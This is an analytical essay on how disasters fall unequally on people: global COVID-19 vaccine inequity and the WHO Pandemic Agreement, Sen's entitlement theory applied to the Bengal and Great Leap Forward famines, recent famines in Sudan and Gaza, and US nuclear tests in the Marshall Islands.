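The team also modelled a larger supply of doses, enough for every country to meet the targets. Meeting COVAX's 20 per cent target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and meeting the WHO's 40 per cent target another 599,300. About 200,000 of those 599,300 deaths were in low-income countries, equal to 18 per cent of the excess deaths those countries had suffered since the start of the pandemic.

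These numbers are smaller than the gap in coverage might suggest, partly because the targets were modest. A country that had vaccinated 40 per cent of its people would still have been far behind rich countries. Watson and colleagues also assumed that infected people of the same age were equally likely to die everywhere, whereas Levin and colleagues found the risk to be about twice as high in developing countries. Missing the targets may therefore have led to more deaths than Watson and colleagues estimated.

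Gozzi and colleagues estimated how many COVID-19 deaths 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries would have avoided if they had vaccinated people as fast as the United States. They fitted a model to each country's recorded deaths between October 2020 and October 2021, then replaced the country's vaccination rate with the American one and gave the extra doses to the oldest people first. In the model, deaths fell by 54 to 94 per cent, depending on the country. Indonesia would have had about 149,000 fewer deaths, and Uganda and Afghanistan would have avoided more than 90 per cent of theirs. At the European Union's vaccination rate, deaths across the 20 countries would have fallen by 40 to 90 per cent.

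Another scenario kept each country's actual number of doses but started its vaccination campaign on 14 December 2020, when the American one began. The real campaigns started one to four months later. The earlier start alone would have prevented 6 to 50 per cent of deaths. It would have helped Morocco most, because the country had a fairly large supply and would have used it before the more contagious Delta variant arrived. In Zambia, a four-month head start would have done less because the country had so few doses.

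Lockdowns could not easily have saved as many lives as vaccination at American rates would have. To save that many, nearly half of the countries would have needed to cut transmission by a further 40 per cent or more for four months.

The main weakness of this study is that Gozzi and colleagues ignored the limits on global supply. Vaccinating half of humanity at the American rate in early 2021 would have required either far more doses or far fewer for everyone else. The results show how much the lack of vaccines harmed these countries, but not how much of that harm fairer sharing could have prevented.

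Moore and colleagues modelled how COVID-19 deaths in 152 countries would have changed if, from January 2021, the same total supply of vaccines had been divided in proportion to the number of people still unvaccinated in each country. In the model, about 1.3 million fewer people died worldwide. Deaths fell by 39 per cent in low-income countries and 25 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, but rose by 22 per cent in high-income countries if people there behaved as they actually had. If rich countries waited to share doses until they had vaccinated everyone over 40, most of the benefit was lost, because by then the virus had already spread widely in the countries receiving the doses.

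Moore and colleagues estimated that if rich countries had also kept restrictions for longer, global deaths would have fallen by 37 per cent, from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. That figure is hard to believe because their model tied the appearance of new variants to total infections, so Delta never arises in this scenario. Scientists traced Delta to Indian samples from October 2020, before any country had vaccines to share.

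CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a separate study of 141 countries, which found that distributing doses equally among them would have raised the number of lives saved in that period to 3.03 million. This gain of about 630,000 is smaller than Moore's but covers less time. Both studies suggest that sharing the existing doses more equally would have saved around a million more lives, which is substantial but a small part of the pandemic's toll.

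### How many lives did the vaccines save?

All these estimates depend on how many deaths vaccination prevented overall, and researchers' figures for that differ by a factor of ten or more. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) puts the worldwide total at 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* gives the same figures for the version that a medical journal published in 2025. Only about 1.1 million of these lives were saved before Omicron, the very contagious variant that appeared in November 2021. Watson and colleagues studied roughly this pre-Omicron period.

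Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. They divided people by age and by whether they had caught the virus before vaccination, then multiplied:

Lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × infection fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness against death

Take people aged 70 and over who lived outside care homes and got a vaccine before Omicron and before any infection. There were about 216 million of them. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that 20 per cent would have caught the virus, that 1.8 per cent of those infected would have died, and that vaccines prevented 75 per cent of deaths:

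216 million × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 ≈ 580,000

This is close to the study's own figure of 544,000. But Levin and colleagues put the infection fatality rate for a 75-year-old at 4.6 per cent. With that rate, 40 per cent infected and 90 per cent effectiveness, the estimate is about 3.6 million, six times as many. None of these values is unreasonable, and Ioannidis and colleagues themselves tested 40 per cent infected as the top of their range.

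The studies also differ in whom they count. Ioannidis and colleagues left out people who were protected because those vaccinated were less likely to pass on the virus. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that counting only the vaccinated gives a minimum for the total, provided that vaccination does not increase other people's risk. But this difference explains little of the disagreement, since Watson and colleagues attributed 79 per cent of the lives saved to direct protection.

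A bigger reason is that Watson and colleagues in effect assumed people would have gone back to restaurants and offices even without vaccines. In 2021 many rich countries lifted restrictions because most adults had been vaccinated, and the study kept the resulting rate of spread when it removed the vaccines. Its estimate of 66 lives saved per 10,000 people in high-income countries is 0.66 per cent of the population. If the disease killed 1 per cent of those infected, about two-thirds of the population would have had to catch it within the year. Long before that, governments would probably have reimposed restrictions or people would have stayed at home. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines* found that people became less careful as vaccines arrived, and estimated that early vaccination reduced deaths by between 1 per cent in London and 51 per cent in São Paulo.

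Watson's figure is therefore probably too high, but Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 million looks too low. They cite studies that found vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories and 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, which together exceed their estimate for the whole world. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimated that vaccines saved more than 1.5 million lives in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is also more than Ioannidis's global figure for about the same period. The true number is probably in between, at several million.

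If vaccines saved fewer lives in total, delay also caused fewer deaths, but the benefits were not necessarily shared more equally. Countries outside the high-income group had 84 per cent of the world's people. In Watson's estimate, they accounted for about 60 per cent of the lives saved, while Ioannidis and colleagues think the share was probably less than half. Applying the mortality ratio formula to lives saved instead of deaths, a person in a rich country was about three times as likely to be saved as someone elsewhere on Watson's numbers, and more than five times as likely on Ioannidis's.

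### Were rich countries right to go first?

Governments answer to their own citizens, whose taxes paid for the advance purchases. They could also argue that their populations were older and so had more to gain from each dose. Watson and colleagues estimated that every 10,000 doses saved 46 lives in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. Rich countries' better vaccines and their decision to reopen explained part of the difference, but age clearly mattered too, because the risk of death rises steeply with it.

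The argument from age justifies vaccinating old people first in every country, so it does not support vaccinating Italian students before Ugandan pensioners. When Moore and colleagues modelled distributing doses by age and vulnerability, rich countries kept more doses than under equal sharing, but deaths fell by 30 per cent in low-income countries and rose by 16 per cent in high-income ones. Old people in poor countries were also more likely to die once infected. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* adds that COVID-19 disrupted childhood vaccination and treatment for HIV and malaria in poor countries, so preventing infections would also have saved people from other diseases.

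The study that CIDRAP describes also valued each life saved in dollars, from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland. By that measure, one Swiss life is worth about 157 Afghan lives, and a planner who wanted to maximise economic value would send nearly every dose to the rich. These values largely reflect how much people can afford to pay for safety, so we can't use them to decide who should be protected first.

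Even when vaccines were available, some poor countries had too few refrigerators, vehicles and health workers to deliver them quickly, and many people everywhere did not want them. These problems mattered more as production grew. By mid-2022, the WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, about two-thirds of them through COVAX, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*. That was only 40 per cent of what it needed to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people. Gozzi and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had wasted nearly a billion doses by July 2022.

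Late supply probably also reduced demand, since people who had already survived an infection had less reason to get vaccinated. Poor delivery systems would have limited what a country like Zambia could do with as much vaccine as the United States had in January 2021, but they do not explain why Zambia received no doses for its health workers until April.

*Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* reports that rich countries, with 16 per cent of the world's people, used nearly 40 per cent of the vaccine produced. It also finds that more equal sharing would not have been enough to end the pandemic without a large total supply, though it would have reduced the amount needed.

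### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers will aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. The United States, home of Pfizer and Moderna, had left the negotiations in January 2025.

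Countries cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they have settled an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a share of the products that companies develop from them. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year on 22 May 2026 because they had not agreed. In July, African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data and when a company's obligations should begin. Countries also disagree about whether to write standard contracts into the annex or let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later.

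*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators at the September round were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November 2026 they again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement therefore did not yet bind any country or company at the end of 2026.

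Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that the trade would work even then. A company that can get a pathogen elsewhere does not need to accept the WHO's terms, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence it used. He would prefer governments to impose the obligation when they authorise or buy a vaccine. That would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the most influence over manufacturers are those of large, rich markets, and they would have to consider other countries' needs alongside their own during an emergency.

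The promised 20 per cent is also less generous than it sounds. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have about half the world's people, and they received a little under 20 per cent of the doses in the first seven months of COVID-19 vaccination. The WHO's share could still improve on this, because it would add to what countries buy or make themselves and could go first to countries with no doses.

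### How delay alone can produce a gap

A vaccine is a countermeasure, meaning anything that protects people from a hazard once it has appeared. If a hazard reaches two countries at once but the countermeasure reaches one of them a year earlier, their death rates will differ even if their people are equally exposed and equally healthy. Suppose that a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths among those who receive it, and that coverage is 68.8 per cent in one country and 3.6 per cent in the other, as in the high- and low-income groups in December 2021. Leaving aside the protection of unvaccinated people, the mortality ratio is:

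(1 − 0.036 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.688 × 0.9) ≈ 2.5

If the first country has vaccinated 90 per cent of its old people and the second still only 3.6 per cent, the ratio among the old is about 5.

How many people die because of the delay depends on how many are exposed to the hazard in the meantime. New Zealand began vaccinating late but had kept the virus out, so few people died because of the wait. Uganda's big wave came in the summer of 2021, when hardly anyone there had been vaccinated.

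## Famines: Bengal in 1943 and China in 1959 to 1961

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen challenged most existing explanations of famine, which held that a harvest fails and people starve because there is too little to eat. Those explanations treated famine as a shortage like that of COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, when the world had too few doses however governments shared them out. Sen was nine when famine struck Bengal in 1943. He later recalled starving strangers passing through, while nobody in his family or among his school friends had trouble getting food.

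### Sen's theory of entitlement

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) focuses on hungry people's access to food rather than the size of the harvest. A person's entitlement is the food they can get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it by right. People starve when these sources together provide too little, which can happen in a country with plenty of food.

Imagine a farm labourer who earns 30 rupees a month when rice costs 0.30 rupees a kilogram. His wage buys 100 kg, and his family needs 60 kg. The price then triples to 0.90 rupees while his wage stays the same. He can now buy 33 kg, a third as much as before and about half of what the family needs, though the harvest has barely changed. In general:

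Rice he can buy = daily wage × days of work ÷ price of rice

The labourer's family can therefore starve even at the old price of rice if nobody hires him, which is one reason some people worry about AI taking over paid work. A sharecropper on the next field is much safer because he is paid with a share of the crop, which he can eat. The village fisherman may be worse off than the labourer. If his customers spend so much on rice that they buy half as much fish, and the price of fish stays the same, his earnings will buy only a sixth of the rice they used to.

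A small shortage can become a disaster for some people because others' food is protected. Suppose 100 people normally eat 100 sacks of rice in a season, and the harvest is 5 sacks short. Thirty of them are farmers, who keep 30 sacks. Another 40 have rising wages or an employer who feeds them, so they still eat 40 sacks. Traders and nervous households store an extra 5. That leaves 20 sacks for the other 30 people, a third less than they need, and the price will rise until that is all they can afford.

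In an article published the same year, *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, Sen argued that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per person. Bengal was his main example.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people, in what is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Japan conquered Burma in the spring of 1942, which ended imports of Burmese rice and put an enemy army on Bengal's border. In October a cyclone devastated the coastal district of Midnapore. A fungal disease also damaged the winter rice crop, the largest of the year's harvests.

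The government of India was paying for much of the war by printing money, and soldiers and contractors were spending it in Bengal. In Calcutta, Bengal's capital, the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. By October, buyers in parts of eastern Bengal were paying 80 rupees or more, but farm wages had risen far less.

Meanwhile, British officials feared a Japanese invasion and removed or destroyed around 45,000 boats, most of the larger ones in the coastal districts, so that the invaders could not use them. Fishermen and the boatmen who carried goods through the delta lost their livelihoods, and food became harder to move. Under a similar "denial" policy for rice, government agents bought about 40,000 tonnes in districts they thought might fall. This was less than half a per cent of what the province ate in a year,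 but the buying had a larger effect on traders and farmers, who saw the government paying almost any price and held on to their own stocks.

Calcutta's munitions factories, docks and railways were essential to the war, so the government and large employers supplied their workers with rice at controlled prices. Their grain purchases in the countryside drove up prices there for everyone without such a job. Other Indian provinces stopped traders from sending grain to Bengal, and the British war cabinet, short of ships, refused or cut back repeated requests for imports.

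A survey by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues, which Sen analysed, asked thousands of village families how they had fared. Fishermen, transport workers, farm labourers and women who husked rice for a living were among the most likely to become destitute, while peasant farmers and sharecroppers were among the least likely. Mortality was especially high in Midnapore and in eastern districts such as Chittagong, Noakhali and Dacca. Most of the large number of people who died on the streets of Calcutta had walked in from the countryside, and few of the city's own residents starved.

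Estimates of the Bengal death toll range from 1.5 million to nearly 4 million. The lowest comes from the official Famine Inquiry Commission of 1945, which relied on a registration system that had partly broken down. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated about 2.1 million, Sen about 3 million and the historian Paul Greenough up to 3.8 million. The total depends on how many deaths went unregistered and on when the famine is considered to have ended, since malaria, smallpox and cholera kept killing weakened people long after the good harvest of December 1943. Dyson and Maharatna's figure is about 3.5 per cent of Bengal's population, but the share of people in landless families who died was certainly much higher.

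### Did Bengal have enough rice?

Sen calculated that the supply of rice and wheat in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average for the previous five years, and at least 9 per cent higher per person than in 1941, when there was no famine. He therefore argued that a fall in the food supply could not have been the main cause.

Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, thinks this view of famine is dangerous as well as wrong, because a government that believes it has enough food will try to redistribute it instead of importing more. He blames the three million deaths on the authorities' failure to understand the shortage. One of his objections is that the comparison with 1941 ignores food stored from earlier harvests. People can get through a bad year by eating their stores, but they then start the next one with less. If little rice was left at the end of 1942, the new crop had to feed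 the province by itself, and Bowbrick argues that famine was then inevitable without large imports.

Grain traders at the time thought much the same. They also suspected that officials had overestimated the December crop, so they bought grain and made a lot of money. If they had been wrong about the shortage, many should have lost money when they had to sell. Their profits are decent but not conclusive evidence for Bowbrick, because a trader who helped create a panic could also profit by selling before it ended. A government search in June 1943 found few large hoards in the countryside, but it did not cover Calcutta.

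The historian Mark Tauger questioned the official crop estimates, which depended heavily on the impressions of local officials. He used measurements from two rice research stations, where brown spot, a fungal disease, had cut the yields of many varieties by more than half between 1941 and 1942. But two stations can't represent a province the size of Bengal, and losses that large everywhere would probably have killed far more people.

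Sen replied to Bowbrick in 1986. He had allowed for stocks carried over from earlier years by averaging the supply over two and three years, and 1943 still did not look exceptional. He also pointed out that his theory never ruled out shortages, since a failed harvest destroys the entitlement of the farmers who grew it and may raise prices for everyone else. A shortage alone can't explain why labourers and fishermen died while clerks in Calcutta did not.

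In 2019 Vimal Mishra and colleagues used weather records to reconstruct soil moisture in India since 1870. They found that drought could explain most of the country's major famines, but not Bengal's, which they concluded was caused by policy failure. Their work rules out drought, but nobody in the dispute over Bengal was relying much on drought, and a model of soil moisture can't detect a fungus or a cyclone.

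The shortage was probably larger than Sen thought, but this weakens his argument less than Bowbrick supposes. If the harvest in the earlier example is 15 sacks short instead of 5, and the same people are protected, the last 30 people have 10 sacks, a third of what they need. The size of the crop therefore greatly affects the death toll. But equal shares would have given everyone 85 per cent of their usual food, which would have meant real hunger but far fewer deaths. Importing grain and sharing food more equally would both have saved lives, and the government was slow to do either. Declaring a famine would have obliged it to provide food and paid work, but it never did so, and its acting governor explained that it did not have the food to give.

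### China's Great Leap Forward

Markets had much less to do with China's famine than with Bengal's. By 1958 the Communist government had abolished private farming and was the only legal buyer of grain. That year Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. Officials merged villages into huge communes, took farmers from the fields to make steel and build dams, and promoted planting methods that did not work.

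Local officials competed to report enormous harvests because modest figures could end their careers. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, then later admitted it was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 67 million, or 40 per cent, up from about 25 per cent in 1957. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy that summer, Mao removed him. Officials who reported hunger then risked being accused of disloyalty, as he had been, and some officials sent militias to search farmers' homes for grain that did not exist.

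The state used the grain to feed the cities, fill its granaries and pay for imported machinery. It exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959, enough to keep some 20 million people alive for a year. Registered city residents had a right to a ration, while farmers had only what their commune kept after the state took its share. A 1958 registration law made it hard for farmers to move to a city, and in some of the worst-hit areas officials blocked the roads so that starving people could not leave or tell outsiders about the famine.

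China's official statistics, published many years later, give these death rates per 1,000 people:

| Year | Cities | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| 1958 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| 1959 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1960 | 13.8 | 28.6 |
| 1961 | 11.4 | 14.6 |

In 1960 China's rural death rate was about twice the urban one. The increase since 1957 was 3.3 times as large in the countryside (17.5 deaths per 1,000 people) as in the cities (5.3). The true ratio was probably higher, because rural officials had more deaths to hide. City people also went hungry, and the government cut their rations, but few cities had death rates close to that of Anhui province, where the official rate for 1960 was about 69 per 1,000, compared with about 7 in Shanghai.

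Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in rural areas, or roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the rural population. They found that death rates varied widely between rural areas. On average, the countryside kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if everyone there had received an equal share. Mortality was higher in places that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years.

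They attribute it to how the state set its quotas. Planners took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive regions than from poor ones, and they could not adjust the quotas when the harvest fell short. The table shows how this could starve the better farming region first. It uses invented figures, in kilograms of grain per person, and assumes a person needs 200 kg a year.

| | Productive region | Poor region |
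|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Quota | 280 | 80 |
| Planned to remain | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest, 15 per cent smaller | 425 | 255 |
| What remains after the quota | 145 | 175 |

If the planners mean to leave everyone with an amount *R*, the expected harvest is *H* and a fraction *s* of it fails, then:

Food that remains = *R* − *s* × *H*

The more grain a region was expected to grow, the less its people have left. In the example, the two regions together still grow 340 kg per person, far more than anyone needs, yet both go hungry. Exaggerated harvest reports made this worse because they raised *H* without adding any grain.

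Meng and colleagues conclude that this system was necessary to produce the pattern they found, but it does not account for the whole famine. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provincial leaders who were close to promotion took more grain than their peers, which suggests that career ambitions mattered as well as the formula. Mao's government also kept exporting grain, which no quota rule explains.

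Farmers bore almost all of any error in the harvest plan, because the Chinese government had promised the cities a fixed ration and wanted a fixed amount for industry. The government had redistributed land and spoke constantly of equality, and it meant the quota rule to be fair. The rule took most from those who grew most and would have left villages with similar amounts if the harvest had matched the plan. The worst of the famine ended after 1960, when the government imported wheat, lowered its quotas and sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside.

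### Do democracies have famines?

Colonial Bengal and Communist China had opposite economic systems, but in both famines there was food that could have saved many of those who died. Bengal's neighbours and Australia had grain, while China had grain in its own granaries and was exporting it. In both places, the people who starved could not remove those who decided where the food went. Models of famine after a nuclear war assume much deeper crop losses, so there might be far less food to share.

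Sen concluded from such cases that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He argues that elections give a government a strong motive to prevent mass starvation, and that a free press tells it where people are starving before it is too late. China's leaders lacked both, and by Sen's account they believed, as the famine approached its peak, that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

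India is Sen's best evidence. It had famines until British rule ended in 1947 and has had none on that scale since, despite severe droughts. In 1973, the Maharashtra state government employed up to 5 million people on public works so that they could buy food after their crops failed. This fits Sen's theory, since the wages restored people's entitlements and traders brought in the grain. Some people still died, and one estimate puts the excess deaths at about 130,000. That is small compared with Bengal, but large enough that it is unclear whether to call it a famine.

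Colonial Bengal already had some of what Sen recommends. It had an elected provincial ministry, although only a small minority of people could vote and British officials kept control of the war economy. It also had lively newspapers. In August 1943 the Calcutta *Statesman* published photographs of the dying, which shamed the authorities and probably hastened relief, but the famine was already months old. Ireland had about a hundred members in the British parliament in the 1840s, when roughly a million Irish people died after the potato crop failed, but few of the poor could vote and the Irish members were easily outnumbered.

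Sudan in 1988 is a harder case for Sen, because it had an elected government and a fairly free press. By common estimates, about 250,000 people died in a famine in the south, where the government was fighting a rebellion and armed militias were raiding farms. Defenders of Sen can reply that Sudan was not a functioning democracy, since war had prevented voting in much of the south. But if every famine counts as proof that the democracy was not functioning, Sen's claim can't be proved wrong. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had elected governments during severe food crises, though far fewer people died.

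The claim holds up better in a narrower form, that governments rarely let large numbers of their own voters starve in public. That doesn't protect people who can't vote for their government, or whom the majority regards as the enemy. It also does little against hunger that kills slowly. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India had nearly 4 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. About every eight years, these extra deaths in democratic India equaled the toll of China's famine, and no government fell because of them.

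Part of the pattern may have nothing to do with elections. Stable democracies tend to be richer and have fewer civil wars, and wealth and peace each prevent famine on their own. India was very poor in 1973, so wealth can't be the whole explanation, but peace might be a large part of it.

### Sudan and Gaza

Governments and aid agencies now rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed monitor that grades hunger in five phases. It normally classifies an area as in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least 2 people per 10,000 every day. At that rate, about 7 per cent of the population would die in a year. If investigators can't properly count the dead, IPC experts can still find famine "with reasonable evidence" when the other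 signs are clear.

In Sudan, the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. IPC's *Sudan* (2025) reported that in September 2025 there was famine in El Fasher, in the western region of Darfur, and in Kadugli, a besieged town in South Kordofan. About 375,000 people were in the worst phase, Catastrophe, and 98 per cent of them lived in Darfur and Kordofan. Hunger had fallen in Khartoum and two other states where fighting had eased. This was the main reason 3.4 million fewer Sudanese faced crisis-level hunger or worse than in the previous analysis, even though September is the hungriest time of year, just before the harvest.

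By May 2026 no area was officially in famine, though 135,000 people were still in Catastrophe. IPC's *Sudan* (2026) attributes much of the improvement in El Fasher and Kadugli to starving people leaving for places with better supplies. In Um Baru, a part of North Darfur that aid workers could barely reach, 53 per cent of children were acutely malnourished. The experts who review these findings described the deliberate destruction of markets, clinics and water points there.

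Entitlement theory fits famines caused by armed attacks or sieges less neatly than it fits Bengal. Sen defined entitlement by the legal ways of getting food, so the theory doesn't easily account for a militia that illegally burns a market. People in a besieged town may also have money and still find nothing to buy.

The IPC's May analysis relied on forecasts of good rain, but a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall elsewhere, brought drought to more than half of Sudan. According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the rains came in late September, too late for most cereal crops. Surveys of two camps for displaced people in South Darfur found 38 and 31 per cent of children acutely malnourished, both above the famine threshold. Only about a quarter of the children expected to need treatment for the most dangerous form of malnutrition had received it, and up to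 two-thirds of those left untreated could die.

The same El Niño hit Central America, where the first growing season of 2026 was the driest in four decades and many areas lost more than 75 per cent of their crops. Millions of people there are going hungry, but the UN's food agencies have not identified a risk of famine. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), published on 27 November, did identify one in Sudan and South Sudan. The agencies are most concerned about those two countries, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria, and armed conflict is among the main causes of hunger in all five. Drought threatens both Central America and Sudan, but war has left the Sudanese far more vulnerable to it.

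The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine with reasonable evidence in August 2025 in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and called it "entirely man-made". Twenty-two months of war between Israel and Hamas had damaged nearly 90 per cent of the Gaza Strip's cropland, and almost none of the territory's 2.1 million people could leave, so they depended on what Israel allowed in. Israel holds competitive elections, but people in Gaza can't vote in them, and they have had no parliamentary election of their own since 2006.

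Israel rejected the finding and the IPC's later, milder ones, pointing to its aid deliveries and accusing the monitor of flawed methods, as Halabi (2026) reports in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*. The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the 2025 case, and the committee had to judge it after the original analysts could not reach a conclusion. But later events support the committee. A ceasefire in October 2025 let in much more food, and the number of children enrolled in malnutrition treatment fell from nearly 17,000 in August 2025 to about 2,900 the following March, according to IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026). Treatment had become easier to get by then, so enrolment should have risen if hunger had stayed the same.

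By mid-2026 child malnutrition in Gaza was back to a level the IPC calls acceptable, but 59 per cent of people still faced crisis-level hunger or worse, and some 83 per cent of households had no source of income. Mercy Corps' *Statement on Release of Latest IPC Hunger Report in Gaza* (2026) warns that food may be on sale at prices people can't afford, much as it was in Bengal. The IPC estimates that without food aid 90 per cent of the population would face high levels of hunger.

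Their entitlement to food therefore depends on distant donors and on the authorities who control the crossings. Food aid reached 2.13 million people in Gaza in November 2025 and 1.49 million in May 2026. FAO reports that funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of greatest concern outside Gaza fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, although the danger had not passed in any of them.

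## Nuclear testing in the Pacific

Governments chose where to test nuclear weapons, but not where influenza or COVID-19 would strike. Between 1946 and 1996, the United States, Britain and France set off about 300 nuclear devices in the Pacific islands, all in territories they governed from far away.

### How fallout reaches people

When a bomb explodes near the ground, it sucks up soil or coral and mixes it with radioactive material. Fallout is the dust that later falls from the cloud. Three US National Cancer Institute researchers, writing in American Scientist (2006), call fallout local within 50 to 500 km of the explosion, regional from 500 to 3,000 km and global beyond that. Large particles land nearby within hours. Very powerful bombs also push fine particles more than 10 km up, where they can stay for years and spread around the world.

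Distance reduces the dose because the cloud thins out and because its radioactivity decays on the way. A common approximation is:

Dose rate after *t* hours = dose rate after one hour × *t*⁻¹·²

By this rule, dust that lands after 22 hours gives off about a fifth as much radiation as the same dust landing after five and a half hours. Wind can matter as much as distance. It often blows in different directions at different heights, which can split a cloud. A rain shower can also bring down a lot of fallout far from the test.

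Exposure depends on diet and on time spent outdoors, since walls block some of the radiation from the ground. Iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, collects in the thyroid gland. Americans took it in mainly through milk, while Marshall Islanders swallowed fallout that had landed on their food and cooking utensils. Reindeer graze on lichen, which traps fallout, so herding families in the far north of Europe, who eat reindeer, took in more of it than their neighbours. Soininen and Mussalo-Rauhamaa (2021), in *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami*, nevertheless found less cancer overall among the Sami than among other Finns. That is reassuring, though the Sami population is too small for a slight increase to show up.

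Grays measure the energy that radiation deposits in the body, and sieverts measure the expected long-term harm. For most fallout, the two figures are nearly equal when the whole body receives the dose. A whole-body CT scan gives 15 to 20 milligrays (thousandths of a gray). A dose of 2 grays over a few days causes radiation sickness, and about 4 grays kills roughly half of the people who get no treatment.

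### From Bikini to Castle Bravo

The United States took the Marshall Islands, a chain of low coral atolls north-east of New Guinea, from Japan during the Second World War. From 1947 it governed them as a United Nations trust territory, under an agreement that required it to protect the islanders' land and health. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States conducted 67 nuclear tests there, though some counts give 65 or 66. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) puts the tests' combined power at more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

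In February 1946 the American military governor asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for the good of mankind. They agreed, though they had little power to refuse. The navy moved them to Rongerik, an atoll with too little food, and by early 1948 they were close to starving. They ended up on Kili, a small island with no lagoon to fish in. Some returned to Bikini in the early 1970s after American officials declared it safe, but officials removed them again in 1978 because radioactive caesium from local food was building up in their bodies.

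On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its designers expected 5 or 6 megatons, equivalent to 5 or 6 million tonnes of TNT. The explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. The wind forecast had worsened during the night, but the commanders went ahead. Fallout that they had expected to land in the open sea came down on inhabited atolls to the east.

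The numbers of people, arrival times and doses in the table come from American Scientist, and the evacuation times come from official accounts of the operation. The doses are from radiation sources outside the body.

| Atoll | People | Fallout arrived after | Evacuation after | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailinginae | 18 Marshallese | 3½ hours | about 58 hours | 1.4 grays |
| Rongelap | 64 Marshallese | 5½ hours | about 51 hours | 2 grays |
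| Rongerik | 28 Americans | 8 hours | 28 to 34 hours | 2.9 grays |
| Utrik | 167 Marshallese | 22 hours | 55 to 78 hours | 0.2 grays |

The Americans running a weather station on Rongerik had an instrument that detected the fallout. They sheltered in metal buildings and left the next day. The high dose listed for them in the table is odd, since a 1956 medical report put their dose at about 0.8 grays. Nobody had warned the islanders on Rongelap, and children played in the white ash. Many people there vomited, lost hair and developed burns. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, received 1.7 to 6 grays on their two-week trip home, and one of them died that September.

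Because fallout is most dangerous when it is fresh, the delay in evacuating Rongelap added fairly little to the harm. By the decay formula, evacuating the islanders with the first weathermen would have spared them only about a fifth of their external dose, while moving them before the test would have spared them all of it. The navy had taken that precaution in 1946, before two tests that were each several hundred times weaker than Bravo.

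American officials sent the Rongelapese home in 1957. The year before, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the bombs, had called their atoll by far the most contaminated place in the world and said it would be interesting to measure how people there took up radioactivity. The islanders stayed until 1985, when they decided to leave and Greenpeace moved them.

### Cancer in the Marshall Islands

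Doctors found the first thyroid nodules among the Rongelapese in 1963. Most of those who were under ten at the time of the Bravo test later developed nodules or an underactive thyroid, and a boy who was one year old at the time died of leukaemia in 1972. The link to fallout is easy to see because the doses were so high and the population so small.

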